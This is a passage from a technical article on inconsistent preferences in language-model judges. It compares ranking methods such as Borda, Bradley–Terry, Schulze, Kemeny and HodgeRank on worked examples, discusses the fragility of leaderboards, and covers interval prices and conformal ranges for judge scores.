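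The remaining penalty covers beliefs and preferences together. A model divides money among investments that each pay out in one possible future, and its allocations are consistent if one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain them all. According to Andrews, nobody appears to have run such a test on language models.

*Revealed Rationality* contains no experiments, but it cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on the purchase index for choices between two goods. Because an old model scored so high, these simple tests would probably show little difference between current models, though tests with more goods and budgets should be harder.

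Very different objectives can all give a penalty of zero. A forecaster who gives rain a 0% chance every day, and no rain a 100% chance, has perfectly coherent probabilities. In a city where it rains every other day, a forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance is incoherent but far more useful. A shopper who spends every budget entirely on apples also passes the purchase test, whatever the household needs. Training on the penalty alone could push a model towards equally crude rules. Andrews therefore recommends the penalties only as a supplement to other training signals.

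The developer must also choose which axioms the model should satisfy. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B strongly preferred a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds. A systematic preference of this kind is an error under the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, but theories with weaker axioms allow it, and some people would want a cautious assistant to have it.

### Consistent and wrong

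A judge can be consistent and still be wrong about every comparison, for example if it always ranks the worse essay above the better one. Liu and colleagues' data contain a milder case. Mistral 7B produced no cycle in 95% of five-summary groups, but of the five models they used to sort summaries, its rankings had the lowest correlation with human rankings, at 0.28. It also changed its choice on 40% of pairs when the summaries swapped places.

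Scoring each answer separately guarantees transitivity, but accuracy can still vary. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B's average scores were higher for the better answer 79.3% of the time when the model scored directly and 72.7% when it wrote an explanation first.

Removing a contradiction can even add errors. Suppose a judge is right about each pair 80% of the time, its errors are independent, and its verdicts on three essays form a cycle. Each verdict in the cycle still has a 60% chance of being right, so reversing one at random to break the cycle is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. Doing better requires more information, which is why ELSPR and REPAIR both use the results of comparing each item with many others.

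The best evidence that consistency and accuracy go together comes from forecasting. Andrews cites work by Paleka and colleagues in which consistency predicted the accuracy of a model's forecasts. Andrews also cites Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting real events correctly and found that its forecasts became more consistent, although consistency was not the target. This supports training for accuracy as a way to improve consistency. The evidence that training for consistency improves accuracy is much weaker, since the judges in ELSPR and REPAIR became more consistent with almost no change in accuracy.

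### Contradictions that reflect a real conflict

A judge may also contradict itself because the criteria conflict, as they do for the three essays in the opening section. Training could produce a judge that always ranks the essays A, B, C. A user who asked the judge to compare A and C would then be told that A is better, although C has better evidence and style, and would not learn from the answer that the criteria conflict.

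The published version of *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the verdicts its filter discards are poor guides to human preferences, which is a good reason not to train on them. The model's verdicts matched human ones in 51.2% of the discarded comparisons and 80.6% of the retained ones. Human annotators agreed with one another on 34.4% of the discarded comparisons and 52.6% of the retained ones.

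But people can disagree about two answers either because the answers are almost equally good or because people value different things. In the first case, the filter removes little useful information. In the second, the judge is trained on fewer disputed comparisons and may still give confident answers on new ones. The agreement figures can't distinguish the two cases.

Asking a model to explain itself before it judges may also hide disagreement between people. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human verdicts each, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between GPT-4o's uncertainty and human disagreement when it compared the answers directly, and 0.19 when it explained itself first. Both correlations are weak, but the same check would be useful after training for consistency, because a judge that had only learned to suppress conflicts would be equally certain about disputed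 and undisputed pairs.

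## How can a ranking be drawn from contradictory comparisons?

Several methods can turn contradictory comparisons into a ranking. They usually agree about options that are far apart, but they can disagree about which option in a cycle comes first because they use different rules for which judgements to override. A ranking drawn from contradictory judgements should therefore be reported with a measure of how contradictory those judgements were.

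### One table, several rankings

Suppose an LLM judge compares each pair of four leaflet drafts 100 times, 50 times in each order. Each row shows how often one draft beat the others.

| Draft | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 45% | 60% | 55% |
| B | 40% | | 70% | 80% | 63% |
| C | 55% | 30% | | 95% | 60% |
| D | 40% | 20% | 5% | | 22% |

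The other three drafts all beat D, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The simplest method ranks the drafts by average win rate, which gives B, C, A, D. With complete data, this is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. B comes first even though A beat it in 60 of their 100 comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry model produces the same order, with scores of 1.42 for B, 1.31 for C, 1.14 for A and 0 for D. These scores imply that A should beat B 43% of the time, well below the actual 60%. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry always ranks drafts by their number of wins. It can disagree with a count of wins when some drafts have faced stronger opponents than others, because only Bradley–Terry allows for the opponent's strength.

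Copeland's method counts how many opponents each draft beats in a majority of comparisons. A, B and C beat two each and D beats none, so the top three tie.

The Schulze method also considers chains of victories, and gives each chain the strength of its weakest victory. A beats B at 60% and B beats C at 70%, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 60%. C's direct win over A is only 55%, so A ranks above C. Doing the same for the other pairs gives the ranking A, B, C, D.

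A minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of verdicts that must be reversed to break every cycle. Here, reversing any one of three verdicts is enough. Reversing C's win over A gives A, B, C, D, reversing A's win over B gives B, C, A, D, and reversing B's win over C gives C, A, B, D. Kemeny's rule can choose among these orders because it counts individual answers instead of majority verdicts. The first order contradicts 190 of the 600 answers, the second 200 and the third 220.

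| Method | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate (Borda) | B, C, A, D | A win counts the same against any opponent |
| Bradley–Terry | B, C, A, D | One score per draft explains every win rate |
| Copeland | A, B and C tied, then D | Only the direction of each majority matters |
| Schulze | A, B, C, D | A chain of wins is as strong as its weakest link |
| Fewest reversed verdicts | Three orders tied, all with D last | Every reversed verdict costs the same |
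| Kemeny | A, B, C, D | Every contradicted answer costs the same |

The methods disagree mainly about A, which is first under Schulze and Kemeny but third by average win rate. Much of the difference arises because A won only 60% of its comparisons with D, while C won 95%. If all the judgements reflect a single quality scale, a draft that barely beats the worst one is probably not very good, and it is right that this result lowers A's average. If D merely shares some feature with A that the judge likes, the result is weak evidence of how A compares with B or C. Without D, the order by average win rate becomes B, A, C, so including the worst draft moves C ahead of A.

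Ranking by average win rate can put an option second even when it beats every other option. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B always beats C. A's average win rate is 51% and B's is about 75%. Copeland, Schulze and Kemeny would all put A first. According to *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008), if either Borda or Kemeny ranks X first and Y last, the other method also ranks X above Y, but the two orders can otherwise be completely different.

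The choice of method matters less when the data have no cycles. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models on four mathematics tests of 30 problems each, with every model attempting every problem 80 times. The methods' rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by accuracy, depending on the test, which corresponds to about six of the 190 pairs of models changing places. The largest deviations came from a few voting rules and from methods that weight problems by difficulty. But the overall results could not contain a cycle, because one model's lead over another always equals the difference between their numbers of correct answers. The agreement therefore doesn't show how much the choice of method matters when a judge contradicts itself.

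### Counting reversals or weighing them

Reversing the fewest verdicts can mean overriding a very confident one. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, give a four-option example of this. In five of its six pairs, one option wins more than 99% of the time, but dividing all the log odds by ten leaves both of the rankings below unchanged and gives more realistic figures:

- C beats A 92% of the time.
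- A beats B 82% of the time and D 69% of the time.
- D beats C 65% of the time.
- B beats C 62% of the time and D 55% of the time.

The order A, B, D, C requires only one reversal, but it overrides the most confident verdict, C's win over A. The order C, A, B, D requires two, and both are weak. To compare the orders, Liu, Chen and Yan multiply together the win rates of every higher option over every lower one:

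likelihood of an order = product of P(higher option beats lower option) over all pairs.

This is the chance that, if the model were asked about each pair once more, every answer would agree with the order. It is about four times as high for C, A, B, D as for the order with one reversal. In random examples of the kind Liu, Chen and Yan study, the order with the fewest reversals did not have the highest likelihood in 15% of cases with four options and 64% with 32.

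No known method finds the best order quickly for every large set of options. Small sets are manageable, since the standard exact method takes roughly n × 2ⁿ steps for n options, or about 21 million for 20. Liu, Chen and Yan found a much faster exact method for a special case, in which each option i has two numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and the log odds of i beating j are xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ. If every y equals 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, but other values can produce cycles.

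A test of the two-number model used 3,600 sets of LLM judgements, each comparing seven systems on five questions. The model captured 89% of the variation in the log odds. In the sets that contained a cycle, the gap between the likelihood of its order and the best achievable likelihood was 44% smaller than the gap for the Borda order. This shows that the model's order fits the judge's answers better, but it is not evidence that the order is closer to what people prefer.

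Some researchers remove a feedback arc set, a group of judgements whose removal breaks every cycle, before ranking or training. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) combines the judgements of several judges, removes such a set, and ranks the answers by what remains. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses a similar method to produce training rewards, assuming that cycles come mainly from random errors. If the cycles come from conflicting criteria instead, the removed judgements may be as sound as those that are kept.

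Both use a fast approximation. It moves options that beat all the others to the top and options that lose to all the others to the bottom. When neither kind is left, it takes the option with the largest surplus of wins over losses. With the leaflet drafts, D goes to the bottom, which leaves the other three with one win and one loss each. The result then depends on how the program breaks ties, perhaps by the order of the drafts in the file.

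The size of the feedback arc set can also measure inconsistency. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) calculates it for each of 50 prompts and for their majority vote, and compares the results with 50 sets of random verdicts. The comparison is necessary because even random verdicts will partly fit some ranking. However, reversing a few verdicts may do little to bring a ranking closer to the human one, as Gupta and Kumar found for text judges.

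### Separating scores from the cyclic remainder

Judgements that state an amount allow a more informative method. HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues developed, splits the judgements into a part that one set of scores explains and a cyclic remainder that no scores can explain. It chooses the scores s that minimise

Σ (sⱼ − sᵢ − Yᵢⱼ)²,

where Yᵢⱼ is the stated advantage of j over i. If every pair has been judged equally often, an option's score is the sum of its advantages over the others, divided by the number of options.

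In the hotel example from the opening section, the model judged room B worth $40 more than A, C worth $30 more than B, and C worth $100 more than A. Room A's score is (−40 − 100)/3, or −$46.67. B's is (40 − 30)/3, or $3.33, and C's is (100 + 30)/3, or $43.33. Only the differences between these scores matter.

| Step around the loop | Stated | Fitted | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | +$40 | +$50 | −$10 |
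| From B to C | +$30 | +$40 | −$10 |
| From C to A | −$100 | −$90 | −$10 |

The remainder is the same at every step around the loop, so it doesn't favour any room. The squares of the stated amounts add up to 12,500, those of the fitted amounts to 12,200, and those of the remainders to 300. The last two sums always add up to the first, so the cyclic share is 300/12,500, or 2.4%.

The scores alone do not show how large this share is. Suppose another model judges B worth $150 more than A, C worth $140 more than B, and A worth $10 more than C. These answers form a cycle, but HodgeRank gives the same scores as before, with differences of $50, $40 and $90. Each judgement now differs from the fitted value by $100, and the cyclic share is 71%. A program given only the scores would treat both models' valuations as equally reliable. Jiang and colleagues therefore call the remainder a certificate of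 reliability and argue that a ranking without one is incomplete.

The remainder can also show which part of a ranking is doubtful. For each pair in a triple, Jiang and colleagues divide the sum around the loop by three times the fitted difference in scores. If this ratio is larger than 1 in absolute value, the cyclic part is larger than the difference in scores. In the first hotel example the largest ratio is 0.25, and in the second all three ratios exceed 1.

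They applied this to six films, using Netflix customers' ratings. The cyclic share was 30% when they counted only which film each customer rated higher. The two triples that failed the test both contained *Witness* and *October Sky*, and different methods put these two films in different orders.

The test can miss inconsistencies when some pairs have not been compared. If every pair has been compared, any inconsistency in the amounts appears in at least one triple. When pairs are missing, all the complete triples can be consistent while a longer loop is inconsistent. This matters for large studies of language models, which often cover only a fraction of the possible pairs.

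HodgeRank produces the Borda order when every pair is compared the same number of times. For the leaflet drafts, subtracting 50 points from each win rate and applying HodgeRank gives a cyclic share of 30%. Leaving out D raises the share to 78%. The scores therefore account for D's last place but for little of the preferences among the other three drafts.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds the same division into a trained preference model, which gives each answer a score and represents cyclic preferences separately. Allowing for cycles does not always improve predictions. In one of the paper's tests, with Llama 3.1 8B, a plain Bradley–Terry model was right 70.10% of the time, compared with 70.08% for an earlier model that can represent cycles.

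### The nearest consistent preferences

A ranking method can also be seen as a way to repair an agent's preferences. niplav, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, proposes replacing inconsistent preferences with the consistent ones that require the fewest changes. niplav tested this theoretical proposal on small artificial sets of preferences, not on a language model's answers.

An arrow between two options represents a preference, and a missing arrow means the agent cannot compare them. Adding or deleting an arrow counts as one change, so reversing a preference counts as two. The nearest consistent preferences are the complete rankings that need the fewest changes. niplav proves that removing a minimum feedback arc set (the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles) and then filling in the missing comparisons in every consistent way gives these rankings.

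Several rankings can be equally near the original comparisons. The leaflet drafts have three nearest rankings, because any of the three links in the cycle can be reversed. Missing comparisons increase the number. In an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav gives the example of an agent that prefers A to B but cannot compare either with C. C can go first, second or third, so there are again three nearest rankings. Another example, with seven options and only seven preferences, five of which form a cycle, has 49 nearest rankings.

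niplav calls the number of nearest rankings the "confusion" of a set of preferences. In the earlier draft, the average was about 4 for three options and 21 in a sample of sets with five. These averages include many sets with missing or two-way preferences, so they overstate the problem for a judge that must always pick one option. With three options and a forced choice, the six consistent patterns have one nearest ranking each and the two cycles have three, so the average is 1.5.

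When several rankings are equally near to an agent's comparisons, picking one adds a preference that the agent never expressed. The nearest ranking can also reverse a preference within a smaller group of options that the agent ranks consistently, as niplav shows. For example, an agent might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products but not among foods in general, and the nearest ranking of all foods could reverse a preference between two fruits. In small examples, the nearest ranking preserved the preferences within such groups more often on average than HodgeRank did, but HodgeRank is much faster to compute.

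Counting changes also treats all preferences as equally important. Reversing a narrow preference between two leaflets counts as much as reversing a strong preference about a medical treatment. A developer who wanted to use this method to repair a model's values would need to weight the changes, and choosing the weights would be a value judgement.

### When a few votes choose the leader

Rankings can be fragile even without a cycle. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. The recalculated scores confirmed every change of leader they report, though removing even fewer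 votes might also have been enough.

| Ranking | Judge | Votes removed | All votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench | LLM | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | people | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one of two closely matched GPT-4 versions lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without these votes, that version moved from second place to first. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such voters may have mis-clicked or not been paying attention.

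Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on LLM judgements. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's greater stability partly to its carefully designed questions and, for the human votes, to its expert judges. MT-Bench also compares only six models, which may help because the leader is less likely to have a close rival.

These are worst cases, and removing votes at random has much less effect. In 100 trials that each removed a random 1% of votes, the leader never changed on any ranking except the one based on Chatbot Arena's human votes, where it stayed the same in 77% of trials. Allowing ties between models with overlapping confidence intervals made four of the seven model rankings more robust, although removing 29 human votes or 75 LLM votes was still enough to change the group in first place on Chatbot Arena. Search Arena, which ranks chatbots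 that search the web, became less robust, since removing 25 votes was enough to change first place, compared with 61 before ties were allowed.

The leaflet example is similarly fragile. Removing nine of the 600 answers, all from A's 45 wins over C, raises C's win rate against A from 55% to just over 60%. A's win over B then becomes the weakest link in the cycle, so the Schulze order changes from A, B, C, D to B, C, A, D. A cycle adds to the fragility because a small change in one link can rearrange every option in it.

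Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are. Developers can easily get this information from LLM judges when they can read the probability of each verdict. A ranking that uses those probabilities would give less weight to near-ties than one that counts every vote equally.

### When to stop short of a full ranking

When the judgements do not settle the order of some options, a ranking should place those options together as a group. The leaflet ranking would therefore list A, B and C together, with a note that they form a cycle, followed by D. The top group is the smallest set of options whose members all beat everything outside it, which voting theorists call the Smith set. Removing that group and finding the smallest such set among the remaining options gives the next one. niplav proves that the nearest consistent rankings always preserve this kind of division, so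 choosing among them can change the order only within the groups.

Counting every narrow majority can make the groups too large, because a single mistaken verdict can join many options together, as it can in ELSPR. The narrowest majorities are therefore worth checking first. With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so C's 55% against A could easily be chance. More comparisons of that pair might show that A beats C, and the ranking A, B, C, D would then follow without contradiction.

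To tell whether more comparisons are likely to help, Pokharel and colleagues measure the coefficient of consistency, which depends on the share of cyclic triples, and the agreement between rankings from separate runs. In a simulation with 30 options and a coefficient of 0.86, the rankings from two runs had a Kendall correlation of about 0.55 when each run used a random 20% of the pairs. The correlation rose steadily as the runs used more pairs, while the estimated coefficient stayed the same on average. High consistency with low agreement between runs therefore suggests that the ranking needs more data. If consistency is low, comparing more pairs can make the ranking repeatable without making the comparisons less contradictory.

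A judge can produce a stable ranking even if it often contradicts itself, so both agreement between runs and consistency need to be measured. In tests of real judges, Qwen 2.5 7B had the best agreement between runs on all four sets of housing and emergency cases, but the lowest consistency on three of them. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent on all four sets but had the worst agreement between runs on two.

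Sometimes a decision still requires one winner from a tied group. For leaflets, the developer can choose by cost or length, or draw from a von Neumann winner, a lottery designed for cyclic preferences. The stakes are higher when the options are people. Pokharel and colleagues note that a household's place in the queue for housing can depend on arbitrary details of how the method breaks cycles. If three households form a cycle and only one home is available, the agency should refer the choice to a caseworker or use a published rule such as time on the waiting list, rather than present one method's order as the judge's assessment of need.

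## Can a range of prices replace a single value?

A range of prices can replace a single value when the options are far enough apart. If a model's answers about three hotel rooms are inconsistent by $30, a range can still show which room is better, but not exactly how much better. An agent that trades only when the whole range favours the trade cannot lose money through a cycle of trades, though the range won't settle whether some offers are worth taking. Most of this theory comes from work on people. Researchers have tested ranges for the scores that LLM judges give, but apparently not price ranges built from a language model's contradictory answers.

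### Two prices and a rule

Interval pricing gives each option a highest buying price and a lowest selling price. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $90 for a hotel voucher but would not sell it for less than $110. At any price in between, she would neither buy nor sell. One option counts as better than another only if its lower price exceeds the other's upper price. This voucher is therefore better than one priced at $60–80, but neither better nor worse than one priced at $100–130.

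Preferences that follow this rule cannot form a cycle. If A's lower price is above B's upper price, and B's lower price is above C's upper price, then A's lower price must be above C's upper price. However, a lack of preference is not transitive. *Representing preferences using intervals* (Öztürk, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2010) describes three objects with values of 10–12, 11–14 and 13–15. The third is better than the first, but the second overlaps both, so there is no preference between it and either of the others.

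In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) argued that such patterns are to be expected because people cannot detect every difference in value. In his example, a person clearly prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, but cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups in a series that goes from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube.

In Luce's semiorders, every option's range has the same width. Interval orders let the widths differ. Norbert Wiener had analysed them before Luce's work, and Peter Fishburn later classified them alongside related structures. Different widths are useful when one option is harder to judge than the rest. If three hotels are clearly ranked and a fourth has no reviews, the fourth hotel's range may overlap all the others. That is impossible with equal widths, because a range that reaches from the worst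 hotel to the best must be wider than the range of the hotel between them.

Ranges also change what counts as a contradiction. Of the 14 contradictory patterns of verdicts on three texts, six have two ties and one preference, as with the coffee. An interval order allows all six, but still rules out the two cycles and the six patterns in which A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C. Many of the contradictions that Brocai and Becker counted have two ties and one preference, so an interval order would allow them.

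The two prices come from Peter Walley's 1991 theory of lower and upper previsions, which *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) summarises. A gamble, meaning an uncertain payment, has a lower prevision, the highest price at which a person would buy it, and an upper prevision, the lowest price at which the person would sell it. The theory sets two conditions:

- The prices must avoid sure loss, so no combination of trades that the person accepts may lose money whatever happens. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) develops ways for a computer to check this.
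- The prices must be coherent, so each buying price must be at least as high as the person's other prices imply. Someone who would pay $40 for one ticket and $30 for another is already willing to pay $70 for both. A top price of $60 for the pair would be incoherent, although it would not cause a sure loss.

### The prices that language models state

The most direct way to get a range is to ask the model for both a selling price and a buying price. Tak and colleagues did this for small goods such as mugs, notebooks and umbrellas. Some prompts told the model that it had just been given the item and asked for the lowest price it would accept. Others told it that it did not own the item and asked for the highest price it would pay. On average, Qwen3 4B would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89. All the models they tested gave lower selling prices than buying prices when the prompt was emotionally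 neutral.

These prices do not form a range, because the lower limit is above the upper one. As an earlier section explained, a dealer can exploit such prices, here for up to $2.72 per item. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) rules them out for this reason. People usually ask more to sell an item than they would pay to buy it, and *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) describes this gap as one of the most robust findings in behavioural economics. Economists often treat this gap as a bias, but it gives a valid range.

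Tak and colleagues tested whether Qwen was treating a sale as a way to get rid of something unwanted. The average selling price was $3.84 when the prompt said the owner wanted to get rid of the item, and $4.13 when it described the item as an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. The difference is in the expected direction, but both prices are far below the buying price, so this interpretation explains little of the gap.

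A developer could treat the two answers as rough estimates of the same value, with the smaller as the buying limit and the larger as the selling limit. The model would then buy at $5.17 or less and sell at $7.89 or more. This would stop the dealer, but it would not show that the item's value lies between the two figures.

Prices also depend on the wording of the question and on the model. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers what models would pay for a feature from their choices, and finds that the estimates vary widely when the questions are paraphrased. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with various inconveniences. For pain at half the tolerance threshold, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at €1 to €5, and GPT-4o at almost €150. Mixtral refused every amount for the pain, although it tended to accept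 any amount for waiting an extra hour for a food delivery.

*Cash or Comfort?* also recalculates each price on 2,000 resampled sets of answers to get its standard deviation. A range based on that standard deviation would cover the uncertainty in fitting a price to the answers, but not the effect of untested wordings, which may be larger.

### Building ranges from contradictory answers

A developer can also calculate ranges from stated differences, even when these contradict one another:

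1. Assume that each stated difference may be wrong by up to some margin e.
2. Find the smallest e for which at least one set of values fits all the answers.
3. Choose a margin at least that large, and find the lowest and highest value that each difference can take.

Linear programming can do both calculations. In the hotel example from the opening section, the model's answers put room B at $40 more than A, C at $30 more than B, and C at $100 more than A. With a margin of e dollars on each answer, C can be worth at most 70 + 2e more than A by the first two answers, and must be worth at least 100 − e more by the third. The answers are consistent only if 70 + 2e ≥ 100 − e, so the smallest possible margin is $10.

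With a margin of exactly $10, only the differences $50, $40 and $90 fit. These amounts also minimize the squared error. With a margin of $15, each difference can take a range of values.

| Difference | Stated | Range from this answer alone | Range from all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | $40 | $25–55 | $40–55 |
| C − B | $30 | $15–45 | $30–45 |
| C − A | $100 | $85–115 | $85–100 |

The ranges in the last column are narrower because each answer also limits the others. If B were worth only $25 more than A, C could be worth at most $70 more than A, less than the $85 that the third answer requires. The same reasoning applies in Walley's coherence condition, where a person's other prices can raise the price for a gamble.

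All three ranges are above zero, so they settle the order, with C best and A worst. They also settle many trades:

| Swap | Accept if it costs | Refuse if it costs | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | less than $40 | more than $55 | $40–55 |
| B for C | less than $30 | more than $45 | $30–45 |
| A for C | less than $85 | more than $100 | $85–100 |

With the original amounts, a dealer could profit by getting the agent to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. An agent that uses the ranges pays at most $85 for the first swap and demands at least $45 for the second and at least $55 for the third, so it gains at least $15 overall.

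No other circle of trades can make this agent lose money either. Every trade it accepts leaves it at least as well off as before, according to any single set of values that fits the answers. If it ends with the same room it started with, only its money can have changed, so it cannot have less money than at the start.

The agent should keep a range for the difference in value between each pair of rooms, not just a range for each room. If A's value is set at zero, B is worth $40–55 and C $85–100. Subtracting these ranges puts C between $30 and $60 above B, although the answers rule out a difference of more than $45. An agent using only the room ranges would therefore be undecided about paying $50 to swap B for C, when it should refuse.

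Ranges can also distinguish between sets of answers that produce the same single scores. In the previous section, HodgeRank gave the same scores for the first model and a second model, which judged B worth $150 more than A, C worth $140 more than B, and A worth $10 more than C. The second model's smallest possible margin is $100, compared with $10 for the first. If the developer again uses one and a half times the minimum, the margin is $150. B is then worth $0 to $150 more than A, and C is worth between $10 less and $140 more than either A or B, so no room is clearly better than another.

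### How large should the margin be?

The smallest margin is a poor choice for the final ranges because, with three exact answers, it leaves them no width, however badly the answers contradict one another. A better margin would come from separate evidence, such as how much the model's answers change when the question is reworded. The smallest margin can then serve as a check. If rewording changes the hotel answers by only $5 but the smallest possible margin is $10, something besides wording is causing errors.

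A developer who can't settle on one margin can report how large the margin can get before a conclusion changes. In the first hotel example, C stays above B, and B above A, for any margin below $30, which is three times the minimum.

One extreme answer can widen every range. The smallest margin that makes a loop of answers consistent is how far the loop's sum is from zero, divided by the number of answers in it, and the whole collection needs the largest of these margins. If the model answered $1,000 instead of $100 for A and C, the smallest margin would rise from $10 to $310. Giving each answer its own margin, based on how much it varies, would limit the widening, but only if the extreme answer also varies more than the others.

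### When people state ranges themselves

The procedure above starts from exact answers and adds uncertainty afterwards. *Interval-valued Value Functions from Uncertain Preferences* (García-Zamora and Figueira, 2025) instead starts with a range that people give for each comparison. In one version, a person arranges cards for four objects from best to worst and puts blank cards between them, with more blank cards for a larger difference. Someone unsure how many to use can give a range, such as three to five.

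Suppose the gaps are 3–5, 0–2 and 1–3 cards. The method adds one unit to each because even neighbours with no card between them differ a little, so the differences become 4–6, 1–3 and 2–4 units. Adding the first two ranges in the ordinary way puts the first object 5–9 units above the third. Each further step would widen the range.

García-Zamora and Figueira avoid this with a different definition of consistency. The ranges for objects i, j and k are consistent if

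z_ij + u = z_ik + z_kj,

where z_ij is the range for the difference between i and j, and u is a range centred on zero, here −1 to 1. The extra term is necessary because subtracting a range from itself does not give zero. For example, 4–6 minus 4–6 can be anything from −2 to 2. Taking u out of 5–9 leaves 6–8, and repeating the step for the last object gives 9–11. The four objects then have values of 9–11, 4–6, 2–4 and −1 to 1. García-Zamora and Figueira prove that a table of differences is consistent in this sense exactly when such a set of value ranges can represent it.

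All the ranges in a consistent table must have the same width, as in Luce's semiorders. This keeps the results tidy but may understate the uncertainty. The three stated gaps allow a total between 7 and 13, but the method gives the best object a range of 9–11. If small errors accumulate over many steps, as Ford and colleagues found when they split one price change into several, a range that never widens will be too narrow.

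The choice of comparison rule matters here too. The person put the second object at least one unit above the third, but the objects' ranges, 4–6 and 2–4, meet at 4, so the strict rule for interval pricing gives no preference between them. García-Zamora and Figueira instead rank one object above another if each end of its range is at least as high as the corresponding end of the other's, which keeps the person's order.

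If the stated ranges are inconsistent, the method finds the nearest consistent table. The analyst can show this table to the person as a guide for revising the answers. When nearness is measured by squared errors, the method averages the midpoints as HodgeRank does and sets the common width to the average of the stated widths. Exact answers of $40, $30 and $100 would become $50, $40 and $90 with no range around them, because the width reflects how unsure people say they are, not how much they contradict themselves. García-Zamora and Figueira also mention a version that minimises the largest change, which for exact answers finds the smallest margin e. Their examples are constructed, and none involves a language model.

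### Tested ranges for judges' scores

Gupta and Kumar tested a different kind of range on language models. They used conformal prediction, which puts a range around a model's next answer based on its past errors, and applied it to the four judges and 240 summaries from their study of cycles. Each judge scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The range was meant to contain the average human score, rounded to a whole number.

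For each judge and criterion, the researchers randomly split the summaries in half and measured the judge's absolute error on one half. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 109th smallest of the 120 errors. The prediction set for a new summary contains every score within that threshold of the judge's score. For example, if the threshold is one point, a score of 4 gives the set 3, 4, 5.

The method guarantees that the set will contain the human score at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new summaries resemble the ones used to set the threshold. All 16 combinations of judge and criterion met this target. But the guarantee does not apply to each document. If a fifth of the summaries were of hard documents, the sets could contain the human score for only 60% of those summaries and 97.5% of the rest, and the average would still be 90%.

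The table shows the average number of scores in a set. A set of five rules nothing out.

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

Gupta and Kumar propose using the width of a set to decide which scores to trust. Across all judges and criteria, width correlated with the judge's actual error at 0.576. Within a single criterion, the correlation was much weaker: 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Most of the pooled correlation therefore comes from differences between criteria. The method itself produces these differences, because larger past errors lead to a larger threshold.

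We can learn little about a particular summary from the width of its set, because the width depends only on the threshold and the judge's score. Two summaries that get a 4 from the same judge on the same criterion always get the same set. With a threshold of one point, scores of 1 and 5 have sets of two values and all other scores have sets of three, because the scale ends at 1 and 5. Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting a score when its set has at most two members, which here would mean accepting only scores of 1 and 5.

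They also found that different judges tended to give wide sets to the same documents, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on three of the criteria. They concluded that width measures how hard a document is to judge. But judges that agree on the scores will also tend to agree on the widths, whether or not the documents are hard.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, obtained much narrower ranges from the same collection. They used the probability the judge gave each possible score, so two summaries with the same score could have different ranges. With GPT-4o mini judging consistency, one of their methods produced ranges that averaged 0.69 points wide and covered the human score 91% of the time. Gupta and Kumar's sets for the same judge and criterion contained nearly the whole scale.

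The studies differ in several ways, including the prompts and the number of summaries used for calibration, which was about 800 for Sheng and colleagues. Much of the gap probably arises because Sheng and colleagues' methods learn how the judge's output relates to human scores. If a judge always scores consistency two points too low, such a method can correct for it, while a range centred on the judge's own score must be wide enough to include the human score.

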